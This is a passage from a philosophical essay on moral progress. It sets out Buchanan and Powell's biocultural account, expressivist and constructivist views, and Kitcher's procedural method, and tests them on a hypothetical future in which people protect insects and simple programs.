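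Buchanan and Powell present the provisional stance as a claim about what we know, compatible with both realist and non-realist theories. Lewens (2019), however, suggests in *The Progress of Moral Evolution* that they exaggerate how far their view commits them to a form of moral realism. FitzPatrick (2019), in *Moral Progress for Evolved Rational Creatures*, raises the opposite possibility, that some of their assumptions require moral facts beyond the natural ones.

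### Revising the idea of progress

Our descendants might also revise the concept of moral progress itself. Buchanan and Powell illustrate this by contrasting the end of slavery in the British Empire, which they describe as bloodless, with its end in the United States, which took a civil war that killed around 700,000 combatants. (The description is generous to the British, who put down a large slave rebellion in Jamaica shortly before abolition.) Other things being equal, an improvement is more admirable if nobody had to do anything terrible to achieve it.

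Such clean improvements might become more common, for example if governments increasingly corrected unjust inequalities by legislation and revolutions became rare. Buchanan and Powell call this kind of trend meta-moral progress, meaning progress in how people make progress. If it lasted long enough, people might come to expect clean methods and refuse to call a change progress unless it came about cleanly. Buchanan and Powell use this possibility, which they neither predict nor recommend, to show that our descendants could accept every fact we accept about the American Civil War and still reasonably deny that it was progress in their sense of the word.

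### When to trust a judgement of progress

If a standard is provisional, we need a way to tell good revisions from bad ones. Buchanan and Powell look at the circumstances in which people judge. They think that, other things being equal, a judgement of progress is more reliable if the people making it have good factual information, including information about what happens when people follow the norms in question. It is also more reliable if they deliberate without excluding other points of view, know how earlier generations revised their norms and what the alternatives are, and guard against predictable bias.

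Inequality is the source of bias that worries Buchanan and Powell most. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they argue that people who benefit from an unjust arrangement tend to misjudge its victims, partly because they never have to answer to those victims as equals. They illustrate this with a letter that Tocqueville quotes in *Democracy in America*, written by an aristocratic woman in France before the Revolution. She writes first as a fond grandmother, then mentions in passing that after a tax protest in the village beside the family estate, the authorities broke the leader on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. She approves because she thinks the example will teach people not to throw stones into their governors' gardens.

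Inequality can also produce evidence that seems to justify it. If a society gives women only the most basic schooling and confines them to menial work, few women will have the chance to show what they can do, and daily experience will seem to confirm that they are less rational than men. Buchanan and Powell conclude that people may need to reduce an injustice before they can see clearly that it is one. In their view, people are best placed to judge whether the spread of human rights is progress when those rights are already partly in force.

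This looks circular, because a society's confidence that it has improved would depend on conditions that the improvement created. But astronomers likewise use a new telescope to discover the faults of the old one, and nobody thinks they should go back. It is harder to explain what "reliable" means here. A reliable telescope shows what is there. Buchanan and Powell say they do not mean accurate tracking of facts wholly independent of our reasoning, but they offer no definite alternative. Anti-realists who adopt the conditions will have to provide one, perhaps by saying that these are the conditions under which we would want our values to change.

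### Why the moral circle widens and narrows

The rest of the theory explains when to expect inclusive moralities. It is a reply to writers such as Jonathan Haidt and Stephen Asma, whom Buchanan and Powell call evoconservatives. These writers argue that natural selection made people loyal to their own groups and wary of others, which limits how far they can extend their concern, and that we may have nearly reached that limit.

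Buchanan and Powell first point to what they call the inclusivist anomaly. Many people already believe they have duties to animals, strangers with severe disabilities and people who do not yet exist, none of whom can reciprocate. These beliefs would be very surprising if selection for useful cooperation fully explained morality.

Buchanan and Powell then offer their own explanation, which they call biocultural, and introduce it with the example of water fleas. Some species grow spines and helmets only if they detect the chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. This armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so it is worth having only where there are predators. Biologists call such a trait adaptively plastic, because one set of genes produces different results in different environments, each suited to its surroundings.

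The same reasoning applies to people. Strangers could attack or exploit our ancestors, compete with them for food and bring disease. In Gibbard's reconstruction of the argument, in a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, strangers also offered trade, mates and allies in better times. People who always shunned strangers would have missed these gains, while always welcoming them would sometimes have brought serious harm, so natural selection favoured a conditional response. People who live among signs of danger from outsiders, such as violence, scarcity or epidemics, tend to develop an exclusive morality, which gives little or no standing to anyone outside the group. Where such signs are weak, the exclusive response stays dormant, and an inclusive morality can emerge and last.

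People respond to perceived danger, so a demagogue can narrow a society's sympathies even in safe times by convincing its members that outsiders threaten them. Conversely, people who build institutions that reduce disease, poverty and violence also weaken the signs of danger that trigger exclusion. Brownstein and Kelly are surprised that the book does not include more on climate change, since its theory implies that climate change could be a moral disaster as well as an environmental one.

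Safety explains only part of the change, because people can be safe and still not care about animals. The other part of the explanation is open-ended normativity, the ability to notice which norms one has been following, examine them critically, and change them and one's behaviour as a result. Buchanan had already used this idea against Kitcher in 2012. When people in Britain and America thought about what slavery was like for slaves, some of them changed their norms in this way. So a secure environment lets people hear the case for including outsiders, and reflection can then lead them to norms that go well beyond what was useful to their ancestors.

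Gibbard, a leading expressivist who admires the book, asks what this ability explains. People can change their norms in many directions, including for the worse, and he wants to know why scrutiny has tended to favour inclusion. He suspects that much of the answer is that people are moved by asking how they would feel if someone did the same to them, but he thinks no one can yet explain it fully.

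### How good is the evidence?

The evidence that attitudes to outsiders are flexible is better than the evidence that an evolved switch controls them. According to Clarke (2019), in *The Space Between*, Buchanan and Powell think that hostility to outsiders has an innate basis because it appears in children at around age three, occurs across cultures and operates automatically, and because children treat human groups as if each had a hidden essence. They concede that this does not prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

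Clarke thinks learning could explain all of it. Small children get what they want mostly from relatives who look like them, and they hear a lot about rival groups from sermons and sport. Age three is quite late for an inborn trait to appear, since some behaviours appear within days of birth. Cooking also occurs in every culture, and nobody thinks it is innate. She accepts that hostility to outsiders varies with signs of threat, which fits the theory but would also fit the view that people learn whom to fear.

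Clarke also points out that the fleas become fixed in one form after a short period of development. She thinks Buchanan and Powell would do better to describe a response that can switch on and off throughout life. If the response were set in childhood, a frightening decade would mainly damage the generation that grew up in it. If it can switch at any age, a whole society could turn exclusive within a few years, and perhaps recover as quickly.

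Sterelny, in *Evolutionary Foundations for a Theory of Moral Progress?* (2019), agrees that human morality is flexible and that the evoconservatives are wrong, but he explains the evolution of that flexibility differently. In earlier work, as Clarke reports, he argued that adults organise children's experience so thoroughly that each generation reliably acquires a morality without inheriting it through genes. He also emphasised cooperative foraging and hunting, whereas Buchanan and Powell give priority to war between tribes. If Sterelny is right about children, moralities vary mainly because communities teach different ones, and making people safe would do little unless someone also taught them an inclusive morality.

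The historical evidence does not clearly favour either explanation. Inclusive moralities have spread over the past few centuries in places that were becoming safer and richer, as Buchanan and Powell would expect. But these places also acquired strong states, markets and mass education, and many writers explain the rise of liberal values in other ways. Brownstein and Kelly add that the conditions that made abolition possible may have taken thousands of years of cultural evolution to develop.

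### Inclusion as a luxury

Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good, meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, thinks this concedes most of the argument to the evoconservatives, because it implies that inclusive attitudes cannot take hold in the societies that need them most, those torn by poverty and ethnic violence.

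He recommends changing things like people's disgust and their institutions instead of the range of their sympathies. Disgust is strong, and people can learn to feel it, or stop feeling it, about almost anything. He thinks much of the discrimination against gay people and interracial couples ended because people lost their revulsion, and that wider empathy had little to do with it. Institutions can produce cooperation without goodwill. Millions of people who have never heard of one another cooperate to make a pen because the market pays each of them to do a small part of the work.

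Sauer is persuasive about where to begin in a violent country, and Buchanan and Powell could accept most of what he says, since they agree that selfishly motivated institutions may create the conditions for moral progress. But a market gives no standing to people who have nothing to sell, and the people whom a strategic morality leaves out are also badly placed in a system of exchange. Sauer's proposal is therefore a good way to get some of the benefits of inclusion, but it can't replace inclusion.

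Sterelny also objects to the standard. Some people hold that moral obligations arise only from relationships, such as kinship, friendship or shared membership of a community. In their view, someone who extends full concern to all human beings has misunderstood what obligations are. Sterelny says that Buchanan and Powell beg the question against such people and have not identified the natural facts that would make the inclusive view true and the exclusive one false.

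The threat mechanism cannot fill this gap. That fear produces exclusive moralities does not by itself discredit them, because on the same theory comfort helps to produce inclusive ones, and comfort is not obviously a better guide to the truth. Buchanan and Powell can reply that frightened people are often mistaken about the danger, so some exclusive attitudes rest on false beliefs. But this reply does not apply to someone who has no fear of foreigners and simply thinks he owes them nothing. Against him they have only the particular judgements they started with, such as that slavery was wrong, and arguments based on those judgements.

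### Humility and emptiness

Buchanan and Powell expect readers to complain that their account "purchases humility at the price of vacuity". These readers would object that the account is a list with no single idea behind it, and that Buchanan and Powell will not even promise the list is correct. They would find it more informative to describe an ideal society and measure progress by how near we come to it.

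They answer with a dilemma from the political philosopher Gerald Gaus. If the ideal resembles our own society, we can judge fairly well what living there would be like, but it probably reproduces our blind spots. If it is very different, we cannot tell whether it would be stable, or even good for those who lived there. Someone may reply that the ideal society will suit its members because it will have shaped them into people quite unlike us. Buchanan and Powell answer that we would then know too little about them to say what would suit them. For the same reason, we often know too little about very different descendants to call their way of life a disaster.

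Gaus concludes that we should aim for modest improvements on the present. Buchanan and Powell mostly agree, but they warn that small reforms can leave the deepest injustices untouched because nobody has noticed them. They would reduce this risk by ensuring that disadvantaged people get a serious hearing and by tolerating bold "experiments of living" inside the existing society.

Buchanan and Powell also deny that an account of moral progress has to be unified. Some utilitarians claim to derive all of morality from the principle of utility, and some Kantians from the idea of a fully rational will, but neither derivation has yet won general acceptance. If morality is a collection of different things, moral progress will also take different forms.

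This is a good reply to the demand for unity, but it does less to show that the list has content. Nearly every entry contains a word such as "better", "proper" or "valid", and whether a change counts as progress depends mostly on how that word is applied. If people went back to fighting duels, they could call the change proper demoralisation, and nothing in the definition of that type would show that they were wrong. Buchanan and Powell recognise that such cases can be difficult. They suggest that the old rule against having children outside marriage, which looks like a plain candidate for demoralisation, might be worth keeping in an unjust society that gives poor unmarried mothers no support.

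We can begin to theorise about moral progress before we have a moral theory, though Buchanan and Powell (2019) report in *Reply to Comments* that some critics conclude otherwise. Doctors could tell that patients had recovered from a fever long before they had a theory of fevers, and we can likewise be more confident that abolition was an improvement than we are of any theory that explains why. We would have reason to doubt any theory that implied abolition was not an improvement. Such examples therefore give the standard content, though its guidance becomes less definite for cases less like them.

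The pluralism is especially indefinite when one kind of improvement comes at the expense of another, which is why Clarke calls it "only superficially helpful." Her example is the Borg, aliens in *Star Trek* who share a single mind and forcibly absorb other people into it. A person they absorb joins a larger and more closely cooperating whole, but hardly anyone would call this a moral advance, because it destroys the individual. She argues that closer cooperation tends to reduce individuality, and that we cannot work out from a list of goods how much of one to give up for another. Brownstein and Kelly have a similar worry, that the global institutions which encouraged inclusive values have also weakened families, friendships and local communities. They cite a study of more than 1.5 million people in 166 countries which found that strong social relationships were virtually necessary for being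 very happy.

Buchanan and Powell accept part of this. They make only what they call local judgements, which say that a particular change was for the better, other things being equal. They grant that there may sometimes be no way to decide whether a gain in one respect outweighs a loss in another. We can therefore use their account to judge many separate changes, but often not to reach an overall verdict on a society that has changed in many ways at once. Descendants whose values differ greatly from ours would probably form such a society.

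### Case A: widening the circle, and widening it too far

The helplessness of the insects and programs in Case A was a difficulty for Kitcher, but for Buchanan and Powell it almost counts in the change's favour, because a morality that protects the powerless for their own sake is a very clear example of a subject-centred one. The change would probably count as a better understanding of moral standing. It would also be an improvement in reasoning if our descendants made it because they noticed that they had no good grounds for caring about the pain of dogs while ignoring the pain of bees. If they acted on such reasons, and not only because well-treated insects pollinate more crops, the change would be progress in the robust sense.

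But here too, as for Kitcher, the answer depends on whether these minds have interests. Buchanan and Powell say that shrinking the moral circle can be progress, as when people stop giving standing to sacred objects, rivers or organisms without feeling, at least if the old practice put unacceptable burdens on beings that do matter. They use the word fetishism for treating an unconscious object as if it had human powers, which can be a harmful moral mistake, and giving standing to a program that feels nothing would be the same mistake.

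Our descendants may have to act before they know whether a being matters morally. Buchanan and Powell think that wrongly excluding a being will often do more harm than wrongly including one. This favours protection, but only up to a point, because protection in Case A places a heavy burden on others. The distinction between standing and status helps here, because bees might matter in their own right (standing) but much less than people do (status). Our descendants would then be right to protect bees but wrong to go hungry for their sake.

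The conditions for reliable judgement are of limited help with insects and simple programs. They require our descendants to gather information, watch for bias and make sure every point of view is heard. But our descendants are unsure whether such things have a point of view, and if they do, someone else would have to express it for them. An aristocrat could have learned a great deal about the villagers by talking to them as equals. Nobody can talk to an aphid, so our descendants would have to rely on research.

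So Buchanan and Powell can judge the change in advance only conditionally. It is progress by the best standard we now have if the new minds have interests, if protecting them does not burden others too much, and if our descendants reached their view in good conditions. They would add that our descendants may know better than we do whether these conditions hold, and may have a better standard. Suppose that a century later these descendants discovered that the programs had never felt anything, and stopped protecting them but kept protecting the bees. Buchanan and Powell could count that as progress too, and would have to regard the earlier protection of the programs as a mistake that burdened others.

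## Expressivists: to call a change progress is to endorse it

Buchanan and Powell judge our descendants by the best moral standard we now have, and leave open what makes one standard better than another. Expressivists try to explain what people are doing when they call a standard, or a whole morality, better. Since they take moral judgements to express attitudes or plans, they think someone who says "the abolition of slavery was moral progress" is endorsing abolition.

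When someone calls the rejection of slavery moral progress, part of what she says is ordinary history, which a person who saw nothing wrong with slavery could accept. But she also prefers the later morality to the earlier one, and wants other people to prefer it too. For an expressivist, these attitudes make her statement a claim of progress and not just a report of change.

In *An Ethical Dialogue*, by the philosopher Simon Blackburn, a realist insists that people who learned of the concentration camps needed the crimes to be really evil, not just called evil. The character who holds Blackburn's own view agrees that they were really evil. He says that we say so as "a way of expressing our revulsion and horror", and that the word "really" emphasises that these are the reactions to have.

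A moral attitude must be more than a matter of taste. In *Recent Work in Expressivism*, Neil Sinclair reports Blackburn's proposal that moral attitudes are partly about other attitudes. Roughly, someone who thinks slavery wrong disapproves both of slavery and of people who do not share her disapproval. By contrast, few people who dislike liquorice mind that others enjoy it. On this proposal, a moral judgement already ranks moralities, since anyone who condemns slavery thereby prefers the abolitionist's outlook to the slaveholder's.

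Allan Gibbard's version uses plans. In 1990 he argued that moral judgements are about when people ought to feel guilty for what they have done and when others ought to resent it. In 2003 he added that thinking about what one ought to do is thinking about what to do, so a judgement about what one ought to do expresses a plan, though he later held that such judgements can mix plans with ordinary factual beliefs. People can make plans for situations they will never be in. Someone alive today can plan that, if she were to inherit a plantation in 1750, she would free the slaves on it, and would feel guilty if she did not. That gives her a view about how people with a very different morality should have lived.

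Gibbard himself uses the word "progress" in his review of Buchanan and Powell. He calls the great fall in poverty "improvement as assessed from a moral standpoint", but he reserves moral progress, strictly understood, for "improvement over time in prevailing morality and its hold on us". He finds it undeniable that progress of this stricter kind has occurred, and mentions the abolition of slavery and the wide acceptance of human rights. The phrase "as assessed from a moral standpoint" fits his expressivism, because on that view nobody can assess a change morally without taking a moral standpoint.

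### Would cruelty be wrong if we came to like it?

If calling a change progress expresses approval of it, then progress may seem to be whatever we happen to approve of. If it were, a generation that learned to enjoy cruelty would have made cruelty right.

This objection confuses expressing an attitude with reporting one. Someone who says that it is raining expresses a belief, but she is talking about the weather, and the rain doesn't depend on her belief. An expressivist thinks that "cruelty is wrong" likewise expresses disapproval without being about the speaker's disapproval. Sinclair (2008), in *Free Thinking for Expressivists*, grants that we would make different moral judgements if our attitudes changed, but denies that those judgements would be as appropriate as our present ones. If he suddenly became enthusiastic about torture, he would call it right, but he would be misguided because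 torture would still cause the same pain.

An expressivist can accept that cruelty would be wrong even if we came to like it. Suppose that a century from now the people of some town torment dogs in the main square every summer. Everybody enjoys it and nobody thinks it wrong, but the dogs suffer as much as dogs would now. Our disapproval of cruelty is a response to that suffering, so it extends to the imagined town, and the townspeople's enjoyment only makes the scene worse. When we say that cruelty would be wrong there, we are judging by the attitudes we have now, not the ones we would have if we lived there. This is no odder than using our present beliefs to say that people in a future where everyone thought the earth flat would be mistaken.

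On this reading the sentence is itself a moral claim, and an expressivist can accept it because she shares the attitude it expresses. Other wrongs do depend on what people think. For example, wearing shoes in someone's house is rude only where people mind it. We therefore use moral reasoning about the case to decide whether something would still be wrong if opinions changed. Salinger, writing in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, similarly concludes that we can settle whether morality depends on us only on moral grounds.

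Sinclair makes this more exact by stating the view that morality depends on our opinions as two conditionals: if we think that something is wrong, it is wrong, and if we do not think that it is wrong, it is not. He then needs an account of "if" that works for attitudes as well as beliefs. On the account he uses, someone who accepts "if slavery is wrong, then so is buying what slaves produce" is committed to condemning the purchases if she comes to condemn slavery, and to no longer condemning slavery if she rejects condemning the purchases.

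Someone who accepted Sinclair's two sentences would then commit herself to condemning cruelty when she noticed that she condemned it, and to rejecting that condemnation when she noticed that she did not. Her attitude would be based only on itself. Denying the two sentences means rejecting this way of forming moral attitudes. Blackburn calls the opposite view absurd and thinks nice people would not form their attitudes this way.

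Nick Zangwill objects that this makes the independence of morality from opinion look like an optional piece of niceness. It seems instead to be part of understanding moral words, since anyone who understands them knows that people can apply them wrongly. Sinclair agrees that it is, but thinks expressivists can explain why. He imagines Freddy, who uses the word "blad" to express disapproval and considers it correct whenever he uses it. If someone asks why kicking dogs is blad, Freddy can answer only that he thinks it is or that he disapproves of it, and neither answer gives anyone else a reason to agree. Expressivists think the point of moral language is to help people co-ordinate their attitudes and actions, and since "blad" cannot do this, it isn't a moral word.

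Freddy could not make moral progress either, or at least could not say he had. If he used to call kicking dogs blad and now does not, he was right before and is right now. He has changed, but he cannot see the change as correcting a mistake. Anyone who thinks her own values have improved must reject Freddy's way of talking.

### What still separates expressivists from realists

An expressivist who accepts all this can sound exactly like a realist. Blackburn called the project of earning the right to talk this way quasi-realism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that, if the project succeeds, it becomes the realism it was meant to oppose. A quasi-realist can even accept the Simple Argument, which runs from moral progress to moral facts. Many expressivists think that saying "it is true that slavery is wrong" adds nothing to saying "slavery is wrong", and one can treat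 talk of moral facts the same way. "There are moral facts" then means little more than that some things are right and others wrong.

One remaining difference is how each side explains our moral judgements. Sinclair says that Gibbard and others think someone describes the world in the full sense only if we explain her judgement as an attempt to track some feature of the world, as we do with judgements about rain. Expressivists explain the spread of abolitionism by what people felt, learned and argued, and by their need to live together, without citing the wrongness of slavery as a cause. Kitcher explained John Woolman's change of heart about slavery in a similar way, so he and the expressivists agree on this point.

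### Attitudes towards ways of forming attitudes

Sinclair describes how an expressivist can criticise a morality without only repeating that she disagrees with it. Each of us has tendencies to form moral attitudes in response to what we believe and perceive, such as a tendency to disapprove of acts that cause needless pain. He calls all of a person's tendencies of this kind her moral sensibility. Other people's sensibilities affect how they treat us, so it makes sense to have attitudes towards their sensibilities too. Most people trust attitudes that come from entering into another person's feelings, and distrust those that come from fear, prejudice or fickle habit.

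These second-order attitudes, or attitudes about attitudes, let us compare whole moral outlooks. A slaveholder might never have asked his slaves what their lives are like, become surer that slavery is just when the price of cotton rises, and think it monstrous for anyone to enslave his own children. A critic can object that his view is ignorant, that it changes with his income, and that he applies one rule to his family and another to everyone else. He may care about some of these faults himself, and then the critic can argue with him even if he doesn't already agree about slavery.

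Consistency is one of the things we look for in people's attitudes. Blackburn gives the example of a politician who thinks he must not lie but sees nothing wrong with breaking promises. When we tell him "if lying is wrong, so is breaking promises", we are pointing out an inconsistency in his attitudes and trying to get him to fix it. Blackburn thinks we developed sentences like this to explore whether our attitudes and beliefs are defensible as a whole.

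We can also turn these attitudes on ourselves. A woman may notice that she eats pork happily, that the thought of eating dogs disgusts her, and that she can find no reason for the difference except what her family cooked. If she disapproves of settling moral questions by habit, she has grounds to doubt her own opinion, even before she knows which way to change it. She can also think that descendants who know more about animals and care less about what their grandparents ate might judge better than she does. An expressivist therefore does not have to judge later values by how close they are to her own.

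In *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, Bex-Priestley (2018) says that expressivists usually explain moral doubt as the fear that our judgements might not survive improvements in what we know and how we think. Egan has argued that this account leaves out some mistakes a person could make, and Blackburn has replied.

But the second-order attitudes are themselves moral attitudes, and people differ in them. Somebody who admires hardness and thinks that sympathy clouds the mind will rank the slaveholder above Woolman. Sinclair thinks morality's role in helping people live together can justify the usual preferences, and he has since defended expressivism in a book that emphasizes this role. This brings him quite close to Kitcher and leaves him with some of Kitcher's difficulties. For example, the descendants in Case C co-ordinate very well among themselves while ignoring everybody who cannot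 harm them.

### Kitcher's challenge

In his 2012 replies to critics, Kitcher says that no one has shown how expressivists can make sense of progress. He uses the older term "non-cognitivism", which covers views on which moral judgements are not fundamentally beliefs. He argues that if moral judgements express emotions, non-cognitivists must explain what it means to call people's later emotions more "apt" than their earlier ones. He admires Gibbard's work but finds no such explanation in it, or in the work of any other non-cognitivist he knows.

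Expressivists can explain to Kitcher what people mean when they call later emotions more apt. On Gibbard's view, these people accept norms that call for resentment of slaveholders, and the later emotions fit those norms while the earlier ones did not. On Blackburn's view, they approve more of the later emotions and of the sensibility that produced them. Kitcher's complaint is understandable, though, because one has to assemble this answer from what Gibbard and Blackburn say about moral judgement in general.

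Kitcher may want a way to tell that emotions have improved without relying on anybody's moral attitudes. Gibbard doesn't provide one, and his review of Buchanan and Powell shows that he doesn't think he needs to. He looks for the causes of moral change "once we allow legitimate moral judgments to enter the story of progress", and he is willing to call abolition an improvement without a full account of those causes.

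Kitcher could say that this takes for granted the judgement that needs explaining. But his theory has a similar gap, since he does not claim to prove that the original function of ethics still has authority over us. An expressivist can accept his entire history of ethics and add that the function has authority over us because we endorse performing it. Neither she nor Kitcher could prove to someone who did not endorse performing it that he should.

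### Where the verdict comes from

Expressivism alone doesn't determine whether a future change in values would be progress. That depends on the moral view of whoever is judging, and expressivists can hold almost any moral view. Kramer (2017), in *There's Nothing Quasi About Quasi-Realism*, argues that expressivism, properly understood, is an account of what people do in moral discussion, not a doctrine about right and wrong. He therefore thinks that an expressivist can also believe that morality is strongly objective.

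Expressivism alone does not help us decide which changes are improvements, and some readers will think this a defect. But realism alone does not help us decide either. Someone who believes there are facts about which beings matter still has to find out whether bees do, and has to consider much the same evidence and arguments as an expressivist would. Kitcher, like Buchanan and Powell, can say more about future changes because his theory includes claims about what counts as an improvement. An expressivist can accept or reject those claims on their merits.

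Realists can still complain that, for expressivists, nothing makes one side right once people with different values have finished arguing. *Quasi‐realism and Relativism*, a 2002 review of Blackburn's work, raises a version of this complaint, that different attitudes produce different ethics, each with as good a claim to truth as the others.

When one of Blackburn's characters asks who is to say that one person is right and another wrong, the answer is "we are!" We settle a moral question by making up our minds about it, and once we have, we think that people who reject our view are mistaken. If two people disagree about whether everyone ought to give a tenth of their income to charity, a relativist who tells them that each has their own truth has only avoided deciding whether to give.

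This is a good answer to the claim that all moralities are equally true, because that claim is itself a moral verdict, and hardly anyone accepts it about slavery. It is less reassuring to someone troubled that our descendants could say the same about us. Blackburn can reply that two realists who disagree could also each insist that the facts were on their side. He attributes the wish for something more to "a hankering after authority" that people once satisfied with God.

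That seems uncharitable. A person may hope that her condemnation of slavery rests on more than her own conviction, without wanting anyone to give her orders. An expressivist can point her to the suffering of the slaves and to how carefully the abolitionists formed their views. If she wants a further fact that makes these things count even for people who are indifferent to them, he will say that there isn't one. Whether expressivism is defective depends largely on whether she is right to want such a fact.

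### Case A: two judges

In Case A, our descendants protect insects and simple computer programs at considerable expense. Suppose two people living now, Marta and Owen, hear about this future. Marta thinks that any being that can suffer matters morally. Owen thinks that a being matters only if it has some sense of its own life, including wishes about what will happen to it tomorrow. Both accept that the insects and programs feel pain but have no idea of the future.

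Marta calls the change progress. She thinks our descendants have stopped ignoring something we ought not to ignore, and that this is worth paying more for food and machines. Owen calls it regress, because he thinks the protection takes resources from people, who matter, for beings that do not. If it took nothing from people, he might call it drift.

Marta and Owen agree on every fact about bees, so research could not settle their dispute. An expressivist would say that Marta endorses the descendants' morality and Owen opposes it. Each thinks the other is mistaken, and the expressivist can describe the dispute without taking a side. To say who is right, the expressivist has to give her own view of which minds matter.

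Many real disagreements about insects would be easier to settle. On a version of expressivism that Michael Ridge defends, a moral judgement expresses approval of things that have some feature, together with the belief that a particular thing has it. Two people could share Marta's concern for whatever can suffer and still disagree about Case A because only one of them believed that programs feel anything. Better evidence might then lead them to agree.

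Marta and Owen can also examine how they came by their views. Marta may ask whether Owen would draw the line in the same place if insecticide were less convenient. If he disapproves of moral opinions that change with the price of food, he has to take the question seriously. Owen may ask whether Marta is moved by bees because they are furry and make honey, and whether she feels anything for aphids. They can examine the descendants' views in the same way. Both would think better of the new morality if it came from careful study of insects, and worse of it if a company had spent years persuading the public to pity the programs it sold.

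This could change either of their minds, but it doesn't have to. Owen may find that he would hold his view even if sparing insects required no sacrifice, that he has imagined their pain as vividly as he can, and that he still doesn't believe pain matters in a creature with no sense of the future. Marta will still think he is callous about insects. The descendants would presumably agree with her if they could hear him, and Owen would think they were wrong too.

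## Constructivists and relativists: progress judged by procedure or by non-moral standards

Expressivists leave Marta and Owen to make up their own minds about insects. Constructivists think Marta and Owen's dispute has an answer, which is whatever a suitable way of reasoning would yield. If constructivists are right, we could judge a change in values by how people reached it, or could have reached it, without comparing the new values with our own.

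Arruda (2016), in *The Varieties of Moral Improvement*, argues that constructivists need to explain moral progress at least as much as realists do, although people usually expect the explanation from realists, who believe in facts that a society can get closer to. Constructivists also believe in moral facts, ones that depend on minds, and people can be better or worse at finding these facts and living by them. Arruda adds that, for a constructivist, progress should also mean that the right moral judgements move people to act, or at least could, so a society that only memorised correct principles would not have improved much.

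Arruda then compares three versions of constructivism. Sharon Street's "Humean" version derives what a person has reason to do from the values she already holds, while Korsgaard derives it from what anyone must accept to act at all. Carla Bagnoli treats moral sensibility, which includes the capacity to respect other people, as part of knowing what to do and not just as a means of acting on what one has already decided by reasoning. Arruda concludes that only a view like Bagnoli's can fully account for progress. Street's version might have trouble because a person whose reasons all come from her own values can become more faithful to those values, but it is harder to say how she could acquire better ones.

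### Kitcher's conversation

Kitcher also makes feeling part of the procedure, which he calls democratic contractualism. His 2011 theory was mostly about what ethics is for. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he turns to how people should go about changing it. He hopes that a better method will make progress "less chancy and less bloody" (*A method for moral progress*, 2022).

The method resembles a well-run meeting. Someone wants relief from a situation and raises it, and the others decide whether it is urgent. They then propose responses and try them out, and they can stop when everyone affected would accept one of them. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) sets out three conditions that an ideal conversation of this kind would meet:

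- Everyone whom the outcome might affect takes part.
- All of them have the best possible factual information.
- They regard one another with sympathy and as equals.

Whole societies cannot meet like this, and Kitcher does not expect anyone to call a meeting over every moral problem. He says people deliberating alone should try to follow the course the conversation would take. A change is progressive only if people would keep it through an indefinite series of further decisions, each justified in the same way.

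The acceptance of love between people of the same sex is one of Kitcher's three main historical examples. Until 1967, a man in England who spoke publicly about his sexual relationship with another man was confessing to a crime, so the people most affected could hardly join the discussion. Others were badly informed, and American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Many people also believed they had never met anyone gay, which made sympathy difficult. As more gay people spoke openly, they corrected some of the false beliefs about themselves, and many others learned that someone they loved was gay. People came closer to meeting all three conditions, and condemnation became less common. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, Kitcher thinks past progress was needlessly slow, except in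 this case.

The conditions fit this change well, as we should expect, because Kitcher developed his method by studying it alongside the abolition of slavery and the widening of opportunities for women. A good fit with improvements he had not used to find the conditions would be more impressive.

### Progress like a fair lottery

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* asks whether a change could count as moral progress solely because the right procedure produced it. Rawls called the equivalent idea about justice pure procedural justice. A lottery is an example, because only a fair draw makes someone the rightful winner. A criminal trial is not, because there is a fact about who committed the crime, so even a properly run trial can convict the wrong person. The procedural view of progress, called methodological constitutivism, would let us pursue progress without first knowing the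 ultimate goals of morality. It would also explain why some reform movements succeeded, if they came closer than others to following the procedure.

The paper interprets Kitcher this way and finds two difficulties, one of which concerns people who do not complain. Kitcher uses the term "false consciousness" for cases where a society reserves certain ways of life for one group and some of the people excluded agree that such lives are not for them. If all the women in a patriarchal society think public life is for men, nobody will raise the matter, and even sympathetic men may conclude that nothing is wrong. Kitcher therefore wants societies to review such restrictions from time to time, whether or not anyone objects.

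This duty is hard to justify if the procedure is the only standard. The women acquired their belief from a domineering culture, but a belief with a bad origin might still survive a good conversation. We also can't say that they are mistaken about which lives are appropriate for them, because on this view there is no truth about that apart from what the procedure yields. The paper suggests that constitutivists should give up the idea that people are obliged to make progress when nobody is asking for it.

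Kitcher need not concede so much. His participants have the best possible information, which would include what women have done in other societies and how often people who seemed content have turned out to want something else. This historical record gives them a reason to check whether people who seem content really are, without appeal to a moral truth outside the procedure. They would have no such reason in the most extreme case, where nobody anywhere has tried or imagined another way of living.

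The other difficulty is explaining why progress matters. A person could accept that some change is progress by definition and still reply "Progress, Shmogress!", a joke the paper adapts from the philosopher David Enoch. Kitcher's answer, as the paper reconstructs it, is that following the procedure helps people to flourish, which means that they choose their own plans in life, largely aim those plans at helping others flourish, and have some success. But this shows only that the procedure is useful to us, and most people think that abolishing slavery mattered in itself.

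*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* leaves the question open and proposes comparing morality with money or marriage. A banknote really is worth ten pounds, because people jointly treat it as worth that. Perhaps we also create moral facts together, through a practice we need to make sense of our lives. The comparison shows how facts could depend on us without depending on any one person's opinion. It is less helpful for judging which of these facts are good, since slaveholding societies made human beings into property through the same sort of joint practice.

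### Wilson's stories that run one way

Catherine Wilson, one of Kitcher's critics, argued in 2010 that moral change can resemble theory change in science even if moral realism is false. On her view, a moral judgement stands for many connected beliefs. Sauer's example is the judgement that late-term abortion is almost always wrong, which depends on beliefs about what a fetus is, how doctors perform abortions and how they affect women and society. Evidence about any of these can count against the judgement. When supporters of a view persuade their peers that it does better than its rivals, people come to treat it as true. They can then say that it was always true, for example that it was wrong for Roman fathers to kill their infants even though their society allowed it.

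Wilson thinks we can recognise moral progress by telling stories about changes of mind that are plausible in only one direction. We can easily imagine a slaveholder who turns against slavery because he has learned what his slaves' lives are like, but it is much harder to imagine an abolitionist who comes to favour slavery because she has learned more about it. Other changes of mind are equally plausible in either direction. One person might turn against late abortions after studying how a fetus develops, and another might come to accept them after listening to women who needed them. Wilson thinks the moral claims in cases like this are probably neither true nor false.

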